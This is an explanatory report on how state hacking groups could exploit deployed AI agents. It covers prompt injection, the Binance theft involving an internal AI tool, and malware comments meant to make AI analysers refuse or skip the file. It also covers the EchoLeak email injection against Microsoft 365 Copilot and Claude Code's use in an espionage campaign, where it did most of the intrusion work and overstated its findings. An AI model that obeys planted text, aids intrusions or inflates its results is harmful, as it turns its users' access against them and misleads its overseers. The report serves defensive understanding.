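# How State Intrusion Campaigns Could Exploit Deployed AI Agents

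## What do state intrusion groups do, and what is an AI agent?

A state group is a hacking group that works for a government or takes direction from one. Security professionals call this an advanced persistent threat (APT). State groups break into the networks of ministries, companies and utilities, stay there, and use what they find for espionage, sabotage or theft. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading and answering email, through tools, data sources and memory. Organisations and private people now connect agents to email, files, source code and payment systems. Intruders have always had to work for such access, so it matters whether the established methods of state groups carry over to agents. The main reason to think they might is prompt injection, a weakness in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead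 of those of its user or operator.

### State groups and their methods

Criminals usually need an intrusion to make money fairly soon. A ransomware gang gains nothing by waiting inside a hospital's network for five years. A state group might, because a government pays its staff whether or not the intrusion earns anything, and because the access may only become valuable in a future crisis. A state group also chooses a target for what that target knows or controls, so it won't simply switch to an easier one if the target is well defended.

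Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, is the best-documented example of that patience. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and American and allied partners, reports that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Once it held legitimate accounts, it did very little except explore the systems. It returned to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked, and in one of them it probably copied the database that stores user accounts and hashed passwords from three central login servers over four years. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that provided services to larger ones.

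This behaviour is unusual for spies, and the American agencies assessed with high confidence that Volt Typhoon wanted to be in position to disrupt physical equipment during a conflict. The US Transportation Security Administration, a partner in the advisory, described a wider "strategic shift" in Chinese activity from espionage to preparing for disruption (TSA, 2024). Motive is the least certain part of any such finding, since governments rarely publish all the intelligence behind it. The evidence for the intrusions themselves comes from incident response at the victims.

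Defenders describe what intruders do in a shared vocabulary called ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project began in 2013 as a catalogue of what advanced persistent threats did inside Windows business networks. It sorts behaviour on two main levels. A tactic is the intruder's reason for an action, such as keeping a foothold, and a technique is the way of achieving it, such as logging in with a stolen but valid account. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 178 groups in the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks. (Older documents speak of 14 tactics. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains the difference: MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two.)

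Four of the behaviours that ATT&CK covers matter most for agents. Initial access is the tactic of first getting in, and persistence is the tactic of keeping access after restarts, password changes or partial clean-up. Supply-chain compromise is one technique for initial access. Living off the land means using the legitimate tools and accounts already present at the target, an approach that spans many techniques. Each of the four has a well-documented case that did not involve the victim's AI agents.

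**Initial access through a fake job test.** In December 2024 the FBI (2024), with the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre and Japan's National Police Agency, blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor for stealing $308 million from the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin. The hackers got in through another company, Ginco, which made wallet software for such exchanges. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's DMM* (2024) quotes the FBI's account that in late March 2024 a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee and sent a link to a malicious script presented as a pre-employment test. The employee copied the code to a personal page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Hacker News (2024), citing the same statement, reported that by mid-May the hackers were using the employee's session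 cookies (small files that keep a browser logged in) to impersonate the employee inside Ginco's communications system. Later that month they probably altered a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee, and 4,502.9 bitcoin left the exchange. The case also blurs the line between states and criminals, because the hackers worked for a government and spent two months on one well-chosen employee, but were after money.

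CISA (2025) analysed samples of BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state groups planted on servers that manage an organisation's virtual machines. At one victim, the intruders gained lasting access in April 2024. Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed* quotes the agency's finding that they also reached two central login servers, took over a server that vouches for users' identities to other services, and exported its cryptographic keys. The backdoor gave them access until at least 3 September 2025, about seventeen months after they got in. The stolen keys may matter as much as the malware, because keys from an identity server can let their holder forge logins even after every password has been reset.

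Volt Typhoon usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls. Once inside, the group seldom used malware and instead "lived off the land", meaning it used what was already there. Its operators typed commands into the administration tools that come with Windows, moved between machines with real administrators' credentials, and queried the victims' own security logs to learn who normally logged in and when. CISA believes that in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off an alarm. A defender who searches for malicious software will find little, because the tools and accounts are legitimate.

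**The SolarWinds supply-chain compromise.** SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a network-monitoring program called Orion. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which the company then signed and shipped to customers as usual. About 18,000 organisations downloaded a tainted version, but the hackers went further into only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and roughly a hundred companies. Delivering a backdoor very widely and then choosing a few targets to spy on is typical of a state group. In December 2020 an emergency directive from CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and in April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

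### The parts of an agent

On 1 May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, describes an agent as a language model with external tools, external data sources, memory, planning workflows and the privileges to act. One of its examples, an agent that handles a company's purchasing, helps show what each part does.

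The *model* takes in text and produces text, but it cannot by itself take actions such as approving an invoice. Ordinary software gives it a goal and a description of the available *tools*, which might send emails or release payments. When the model's output names a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the task is done. *Data sources* are whatever the agent reads while working, such as supplier emails, stored contracts and web pages. *Memory* keeps notes from one session for use in later ones. *Permissions* determine which accounts and systems the tools can reach. The agent usually gets this access through access tokens, which are digital keys that let a program use an account or service without a password.

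A chatbot has the first of these parts and perhaps a little of the others. A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do about it, whereas an agent's output goes straight into a tool. Many agents also start without a person when a condition set by their designers is met, such as the arrival of an email. The guidance calls these conditions triggers. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

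An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do if misled, and organisations tend to grant more than it needs. The six agencies mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both break the principle of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the access its task needs.

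Agents also differ in who runs them. An enterprise agent, such as the purchasing agent, belongs to an organisation and works with its systems and data. In principle, the organisation can set the agent's permissions centrally and have a security team read its logs. A person connects a personal agent to their own email, files, browser or accounts, and usually nobody else watches it. State groups have reason to care about both kinds. CISA saw Volt Typhoon target the personal email of key network and IT staff, and the Ginco employee put the fake test on a personal GitHub page. A personal agent with access to an administrator's private mailbox or work laptop could be a way into an employer that has never approved the agent or heard of it.

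### Why text can hijack a model

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The operator's rules, the user's request and an email from a stranger all go into the same sequence. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, writes this input as a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is data such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memory. The model is supposed to follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as material to work on. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and writes the hostile text into $u$. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider gets the hostile text into $d$, and the user is the victim.

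Developers do train models to rank these channels. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the platform's instructions outrank the application developer's, which outrank the user's, and retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. This training makes models less likely to obey hostile text, but they still can. The survey accordingly defines the attacker's problem as finding the text $x$ that maximises the probability that the model's partly random response achieves the attacker's objective. An attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attack worked, estimates this kind of probability for the particular texts that researchers tried.

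With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no test or list of forbidden phrases can cover them all. Most of those texts are gibberish, and according to the survey, working attacks fall into a small number of recurring types. Defenders can study these types, but they still won't have a complete list of attacks.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of the application or the user, and the resulting action may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a document, that would be harmless if the user wanted it. A model that refuses every openly malicious request can therefore still follow an outsider's instructions.

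Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will execute it. In both attacks, untrusted text ends up working as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless thinks the analogy is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). SQL injection can be prevented with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases distinguish commands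 from data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text it receives, so it has no such distinction for a fix to enforce. Engineers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, but both methods impose a distinction that isn't built into the technology.

David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends assuming that it will sometimes be confused and limiting what it can then do. David C also worries that agents could repeat the pattern of SQL injection attacks, which were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protection.

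*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the analogy, but for a different reason. It lists the same root cause for both attacks, a failure to separate instructions from input, but argues that their consequences differ. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can affect whatever the application has permission to do, which for an agent can include sending messages or running code. The two objections are compatible, but the one about consequences is more certain because it follows directly from how people build agents. David C's objection concerns current models, and he hedges it by saying that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A future architecture might separate instructions from input, but nobody has shown one that does so reliably in a general-purpose model. Damianakis and Psounis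 report broad agreement that in practice the problem can be contained but not solved.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK and meant to complement it. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) lists 16 ATLAS tactics. Fourteen are the tactics that ATT&CK had before the April split, among them initial access, persistence and lateral movement (going from the first compromised system or account to others). The other two are gaining access to a model and adapting an attack to AI. Most of the change is in the techniques listed under the tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project that MITRE began in 2024 with banks, security firms and other companies.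 Much of this work concerns agents and language models. In February 2026, MITRE also used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, open-source software that many people run as a personal agent, and find the steps on which attackers most depend (MITRE, 2026).

An entry in ATLAS is weaker evidence that attackers use a technique than an entry in ATT&CK, which records what intruders have done. MITRE says ATLAS draws on both real attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by researchers and security teams, so it can include a technique that no criminal or state group has ever used. In 2026, MITRE added a filter that lets readers separate mature techniques from emerging ones.

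ATLAS also covers both state groups' use of AI as a tool and their attacks on AI that their targets have deployed. News reports tend to conflate the two.

The best-known case of the first is a Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group ran Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The operators posed as security-firm employees testing defences, and they split the work into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, while people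 chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its findings and at times reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign stood out because its software chained techniques together with so little human help. Its methods were otherwise unremarkable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also written by Anthropic staff, matched the campaign to 30 ATT&CK techniques and found about as many for each of dozens of less dangerous users among the 832 banned accounts it studied.

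That campaign would have worked even if none of the 30 or so targets had used AI. The group used Claude Code through accounts it controlled, which Anthropic could monitor and close. In an attack on a deployed agent, the agent belongs to the victim, runs on the victim's account and acts with the victim's permissions. The intruder may supply only a document for the agent to read. Closing the account would shut out the victim. Any traces of the attack that were kept are in the victim's logs, among records of the agent's assigned work.

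## What have state groups been seen doing to AI agents?

As of early December 2026, there is very little public evidence of state groups exploiting or interfering with AI agents, and there are two cases to discuss. In the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI attributes to North Korea, the hackers used an AI tool belonging to Binance. In a smaller case, a group that a security company describes as Russia-aligned planted text in its malware to interfere with any AI system that examined it. Reports of state groups using AI for their own work are far more common, but they concern a different problem.

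Each case needs grading on who did it and what happened to the AI. The best public evidence of who did it is usually a government's statement naming a state group, because governments can draw on intelligence and legal powers that companies lack. Attribution by a security company is slightly weaker, particularly when the company writes "aligned" or "linked", which stops short of claiming that a government gave the orders. Criminal cases are still relevant, because state groups can copy methods that work for criminals. A researcher's demonstration is the weakest evidence of a threat, since it shows only that an attack can succeed against a particular product in a test.

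The American government has named who carried out the Binance theft, but the published accounts don't make clear what the thieves did with the AI tool.

### The theft from Binance

Binance's explanation changed within a week. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October 2026, the day after the theft, suggested that the attacker had got in through the laptop of one DevOps engineer (someone who runs the systems on which a company deploys its software). Binance then found "additional points of breach", according to *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026). On 3 November, it published a longer incident report, covered by Reuters and BleepingComputer, that traced the intrusion back to June.

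In that month an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for an AI coding product and downloaded an altered installer for Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance later noticed unusual activity, replaced the engineer's device and changed the related credentials. Those steps would have ended a routine infection, but the intruders had already learned what the engineer was responsible for and who the engineer's colleagues were.

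Their next target was a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted the engineer on a genuine recruitment platform. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, followed by a request to download a coding test. The engineer downloaded the test to a work computer and, while setting it up, ran malware that Binance's security software did not detect. The hackers who robbed DMM Bitcoin in 2024 had tricked the Ginco employee in much the same way.

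On 20 October the intruders used an internal AI tool to help them move from that computer to those of two wallet engineers. On one engineer's computer they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, which package a program with whatever it needs to run.

Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, and a malicious script in it reached the internal service that signs Binance's transactions. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC on 29 October they moved 233.46 million XRP out of five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet), then moved other currencies, including about 18,270 bitcoin. The transfers continued even after Binance suspended withdrawals. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the intruders had used the signing service to authorise transfers outside the normal withdrawal system,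 and that Binance had to develop a special procedure to cancel those authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses.

ATT&CK has a tactic for each of these steps. The table's matches are based on the published timeline, and an analyst could reasonably assign some steps to different tactics.

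| Date (2026) | Step | ATT&CK tactic | Reported part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Altered installer runs on the first engineer's computer | Initial access, execution | The engineer was looking for an AI coding product |
| June | Intruders learn the engineer's role and colleagues | Collection, serving as reconnaissance for the next attempt | None |
| September | Intruders invent a company and a recruiter | Resource development | None |
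| September | Coding test infects the second engineer's work computer | Initial access, execution | None |
| September | Malware contacts the attackers' server | Command and control | None |
| 20 October | Intruders reach two wallet engineers' computers | Lateral movement | Binance's internal AI tool helped; method undisclosed |
| 20 October | Intruders find the deployment token | Credential access | Unclear |
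| 29 October | Intruders deploy a container with a malicious script | Execution | None |
| 29 October | Cryptocurrency leaves the wallets | Impact | None |

The unusual authorisations on 29 October also served as persistence, because they maintained the thieves' access after Binance had started to shut it off. AI played a part both in June and on 20 October, but only the events of 20 October involved an AI system that the victim ran. In June, AI was just part of the lure, and an engineer looking for a video editor could have ended up with a tampered installer just as easily.

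Accounts differ on when the intrusion began. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that Security Alliance (SEAL), a cryptocurrency security non-profit, believes the intruders first gained access in September. Both dates could be right if the June infection gave the intruders useful information but no lasting access. Eight weeks is far shorter than the years Volt Typhoon spent in American networks, but a little longer than SEAL's estimates for other cryptocurrency thefts, which range from about three to six weeks.

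### The case against North Korea

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor on 31 October, two days after the theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the US Secret Service also blamed the group, and that the FBI published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses where the group was keeping the stolen funds. Anyone can trace the funds from those addresses because the blockchains are public, but the link between the addresses and North Korea is harder for outsiders to check. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig's outlet that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost immediately. If so, people tracing the funds may be following the launderers and learning little about the thieves.

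North Korea denies the theft. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's finding a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). No court has ruled on who was responsible.

Even so, this attribution is about as strong as public ones get. Two American law-enforcement agencies named the group, which has used fake job interviews before. The blockchain-analysis firms Elliptic and Chainalysis also treat the thieves as North Korean, though they may be partly following the FBI's lead. The FBI says TraderTraitor had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so investigators had a good deal of earlier work to compare with.

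### What the intruders did with the AI tool

Accounts of Binance's incident report differ slightly on the AI tool's role. Constantin writes that the intruders used the compromised computer "together with an internal AI tool" to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. EconoTimes says that "tools", in the plural, helped the intruders reach the two engineers' devices. The Korea Herald calls the tool a "springboard" to the deployment token, which might mean that it helped the intruders find the token or only that it helped them reach the computer where the token was.

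These versions agree that the tool belonged to Binance and that the intruders already controlled an employee's computer when they used it. The tool helped them get closer to the people who ran the wallets. Binance later rebuilt it, along with the affected wallet systems. This suggests that the company no longer trusted the tool, although a careful company might rebuild it as a precaution.

None of these reports names the tool or says whether it was an agent. They also do not say which accounts and machines it could reach, whether it acted with the engineer's permissions or broader ones of its own, or what, if anything, the intruders typed into it.

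Several explanations fit what is known. The intruders may have used the tool as the engineer would have, and received whatever it would have given the engineer. They may have taken one of the tool's access tokens and bypassed the model. They may have exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool, or they may have used prompt injection. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* has a headline about hackers who turned Binance's AI "into a weapon", which could describe any of these.

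The right defense depends on how the attack worked. If the intruders used the tool as the engineer would have, the remedy is least privilege. The tool should do less for any one employee, and perhaps require a second person's approval before it touches a colleague's machine. Training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped, because the tool would have been answering an apparently legitimate user. If the intruders stole a token, the remedy is better storage and shorter-lived tokens, and if they exploited a software flaw, it is a patch. Nothing published so far shows that they used prompt injection.

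The first explanation would also make the AI tool a new means of living off the land, as Volt Typhoon did with Windows' own administration tools. An internal AI tool with access to many systems appeals to an intruder for the same reasons, and it may take less expertise to use because it accepts questions in plain language. It is not known whether the thieves at Binance used one this way.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. He told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps, including a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter and an overly broad deployment permission, were all classic and that "none of it required a model." In his view, security experts have asked since 2023 what hackers can do with AI, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI that companies use. He calls the theft the first large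 incident to raise the second question publicly.

Judging by the timeline, Segal is right about most of this. "Only" may be slightly too strong, because he does not mention the authorisations that outlasted the withdrawal freeze, which Binance evidently had no ready way to deal with. The bigger doubt is whether the AI tool affected the outcome. Intruders who control an engineer's work computer often have ordinary ways of reaching other machines, and TraderTraitor had robbed DMM Bitcoin without help from the victim's AI. The tool may have saved the thieves anywhere from an afternoon to weeks of work at Binance. The deployment token looks more important. With it, someone who had broken into an engineer's computer could run a program where it could reach the service that signed transactions for billions of dollars, which would have been dangerous even in a company with no AI.

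### Malware with a message for AI analysts

The second case is much smaller, but its method is public and clearly involves text aimed at a model. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) relays a finding that the Slovak security company ESET posted on X. UAC-0099, a group known to target transport and energy organisations, had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine. The script mainly downloaded and installed a program that fetches further malware. It also contained a comment, which is text that the computer ignores when it runs the script.

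The comment therefore did nothing to the infected computer and was there for a language model to read. Security teams can ask a model what a suspicious file does, which is much quicker than having a person read the code. This comment looked like a request for help with something so dangerous that a model's safety training should make it refuse. ESET thinks the group wanted the model to fixate on the comment and stop analysing the rest of the file. In ATT&CK's terms, the aim was defence evasion.

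Unlike most prompt injections, this one is meant to stop the model from acting, and it relies on the model's caution to trigger a refusal. Stricter safety training could even make a model easier to disrupt in this way. The effect depends largely on how the surrounding software handles refusals. A scanner that records a refusal as "nothing found" would let the malware through. One that sends every refusal to a human analyst would draw attention to the attack, because a script that makes a model refuse is unusual in an email attachment.

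The comment is not known to have worked. The Hacker News reports what ESET believes the group intended, but it doesn't mention any AI system that missed the malware as a result, or say that the Ukrainian target used AI to examine files. The group may have added the comment just in case, as it takes almost no effort to include.

The attribution is also weaker than in the Binance case. The script installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 uses, which is good evidence that the script came from that group. The group's link to the Russian state is less certain. A security company calls it "Russia-aligned", which describes where a group's interests lie and could apply to anything from an intelligence unit to enthusiastic volunteers. On a strict definition, UAC-0099 is only a probable state group.

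Criminal campaigns had already used the trick. In June 2026, researchers found similar text in a set of tampered Python software packages. The security company Socket judged that the text could confuse "weak pipelines", in which a scanner gives the beginning of a file to a model without marking the content as untrusted. Researchers linked earlier waves of that activity to TeamPCP, a criminal group, but somebody had leaked the malware's source code, and after 12 May it became hard to tell who was using it. Finding such a comment in a file is therefore not enough to show that a state is involved.

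### Google's assessment of AI as a target

Google can see more of this activity than most organisations because its threat intelligence group draws on evidence of abuse of its Gemini models and on investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that companies hire after a break-in. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed state groups directly attacking frontier models (the most capable ones) or generative AI products. It had seen many attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities, which it regards as a kind of corporate espionage.

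Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) found that attackers had still not got past the "core security logic" of frontier models. They instead targeted the components around the models, such as the code libraries that connect an application to a model, the connectors that link it to other services, and the files that define an agent's skills. The main examples were TeamPCP's compromise of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to several companies' models, and malicious skills for OpenClaw.

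This finding offers limited reassurance. Google does not explain what counts as core security logic, and the same report lists attackers who got past models' safeguards by inventing a respectable persona. More importantly, an attacker can misuse an agent without breaking its model's security. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access, and its model may be working normally. Google also sells frontier models and has an interest in calling them resilient. Still, its account of where attackers go is plausible, if only because those routes take less effort. Tampering with a library or stealing a key is familiar work, and it gives the attacker the agent's access without having to manipulate the model.

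The May report names state groups only as users of AI. Groups linked to China and North Korea used models to look for software flaws, and one of them, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether attacks on them worked. A suspected Chinese group ran AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. TeamPCP is the only attacker named in the part of the report on AI as a target.

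In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that intruders who gained access to an organisation's AI systems could use its internal models and tools to find and remove sensitive information at scale, or to scout for ways deeper into the network. This was a forecast, prompted by a criminal supply-chain attack. What Binance reported about 20 October resembles the scouting Google described, and the intruder in that case was a state group.

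Google's next report, on 8 September, showed criminals going further. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes TeamPCP malware that planted configuration files to get coding assistants to run the group's scripts. The group also hid text in its code to make AI scanners fail or skip the malicious part, with the same aim as UAC-0099. Other criminals collected coding assistants' settings files, which can contain access keys in plain text, and held stolen models, prompts and source code to ransom. The average price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled during the year. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that TeamPCP altered the descriptions of software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to developers.

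State groups again appeared mostly as users of AI. One Chinese espionage group tried to design an agent that would explore a target's network and decide what to do next, but according to CyberInsider, the group never managed to build it. The nearest case to a state attack on AI systems involved UNC6508, a group linked to China, which broke into cloud environments during a campaign against American medical facilities and ran its own AI model there. A spy who runs a model on someone else's servers doesn't have to send prompts to an AI company that could notice them and close the account.

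Google does not attribute the takeover of an organisation's agent through planted text to a state group, either in the May report or in these accounts of the September one. Criminals have tried it on coding assistants, and researchers have demonstrated it on other agents. At least one state group has probably considered it, given the motive and opportunity, but no public case yet supports that judgement.

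### Why the public record may be misleading

Binance could hardly have kept quiet, because billions of dollars moved across public blockchains within hours and customers could not withdraw their money. A foreign ministry whose email agent had sent documents to a stranger would not face the same pressure to disclose it, and might well prefer to say nothing, either from embarrassment or to watch the intruder for a while.

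Many intrusions also stay hidden for a long time, as those of Volt Typhoon and the BRICKSTORM intruders did. Many organisations have not run agents with serious permissions for nearly that long. A patient group that got into a company's agent in early 2026 could easily still be there, so the lack of a recorded case by December is weak evidence that there are none.

When a victim does investigate, the investigator needs to know what the agent had read before it acted. But a conventional log may record only the action, carried out by a legitimate account with valid permissions. If nobody kept the email or web page the agent read, a prompt injection can look just like the model's own mistake. Greig reports that, according to Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, the intruders there also destroyed their tools and traces as they went. That might be one reason why so little is public about 20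 October.

Segal also points out that an employee who begins to suspect that a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report, and he thinks almost none have done so.

Commercial incentives also encourage exaggeration, because most of the people who publish findings about attacks on AI also sell protection against attacks. ESET and Google sell security products, and Segal's company makes a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls. They may still be right, but they lose nothing by using alarming language. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that everyone who attacks networks can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". That would include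 a spy who uses a model to correct the grammar of an email. The same September report was more careful elsewhere. According to CyberInsider, Google had not seen anyone run a fully autonomous operation that both found unknown flaws and exploited them against real targets.

"AI attack" is also a very loose term. CryptoRank reports that Vercel, a web-hosting company, traced an intrusion to a breached third-party AI tool that was connected to Google Workspace. From that description, any breached application with the same connection might have served the intruder equally well, even without a model. In the Binance case, the launderers moved funds to a new wallet about every 25 seconds, which Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks was more likely ordinary automation overseen by people than the work of an AI agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls inventing a false persona for a model "a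 simple form of prompt injection", but a user who does this in their own account is jailbreaking the model, not attacking someone else's agent.

The main gap in the Binance case is what the intruders did with the AI tool on 20 October. Without that detail, defenders cannot tell whether the best-attributed case on record involved prompt injection. Binance calls its findings preliminary and plans to have independent experts review them, which may fill the gap if the reviewers publish what they find. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no timetable.

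## How can text that an agent reads let an outsider in?

Many state campaigns begin with phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to open a file, follow a link or give up a password. TraderTraitor's fake job tests are an elaborate version. Indirect prompt injection works much the same way, except that the attacker writes the message for an AI agent, whose owner may never see it.

### Phishing compared with prompt injection

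Phishing succeeds only if a message arrives, the reader acts on it, and the reader has access worth using. At Ginco, a fake recruiter sent a link, an employee copied the code, and the employee's session cookies gave the attackers valuable access. The attack would have failed if the employee had been more suspicious, and it might have failed if the employee's account had no access to anything valuable.

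An attack on an agent through text has three requirements. The attacker has to get the text into something the agent reads. The model has to treat it as an instruction, which can happen because models take in instructions and data as one sequence. And the agent's tools have to be able to carry out the instruction.

An attacker's message is more likely to be read by an agent than by a person. People skip much of their email, but an agent that summarises an inbox may read all of it, and some agents start work automatically when a message arrives. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may be possible "without any input directly from the user."

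The bigger change is that an agent, rather than an employee, may decide whether to act on a message. Companies have taught staff for years to distrust urgent requests and odd links, but that training doesn't help if an agent reads the message first. The company may also lose a warning. An employee who recognises a fake can tell the security team, which can search other inboxes for the same message. An agent that rightly ignores planted text may just finish its summary, and nobody learns of the attempt unless the surrounding software raises an alert.

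One planted web page can also reach every agent that visits it. Phishing emails go out in bulk too, but their recipients vary in experience and attention, whereas thousands of agents may run on the same model and fail on the same text. But researchers can find a public page, and a group that wants one ministry's documents gains little from compromising thousands of strangers' shopping assistants. An email or invitation sent to a chosen official suits a state group better.

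An attacker's gain from an injection depends on what the agent can do. Unlike a stolen password or malware, which an intruder can use again later, an injection initially provides only what the agent does while following the text. If the agent can run commands on a developer's computer, that may be enough to install malware, which is initial access in the usual sense. If the agent can only read documents, the attacker may get some of them without ever entering the network, and that might be enough for a spy.

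So far, few attackers seem to have switched from targeting people to targeting agents. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by researchers at the email security company Proofpoint, suggests that they have had little reason to, because targeting people still works so well. Proofpoint calls this speculation, but it fits the Binance theft, where the intruders deceived engineers to get in and used Binance's AI tool only afterwards.

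### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case in which an email could make an enterprise assistant act against its user. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can search a user's email and files to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

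Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months analyzing Copilot and found in January 2025 that an outsider could send an employee an innocent-looking email containing instructions for Copilot, which could then leak the company's internal information. The outsider needed no malware and no account at the company. Copilot was a confused deputy, using the employee's access on the outsider's behalf. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) lists emails, spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk.

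The press called this a "zero-click" attack, but accounts differ on whether the user had to do anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Copilot scans a user's email in the background and would find the message that way. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack took effect when the employee later asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. Reddy and Gujral also assume that the victim asks Copilot something during normal work. In this more detailed account, the user didn't have to open the email or click a link, but did have to use Copilot. That requirement would be little obstacle to a patient group, since an email can sit in a mailbox for weeks until the user asks a relevant question.

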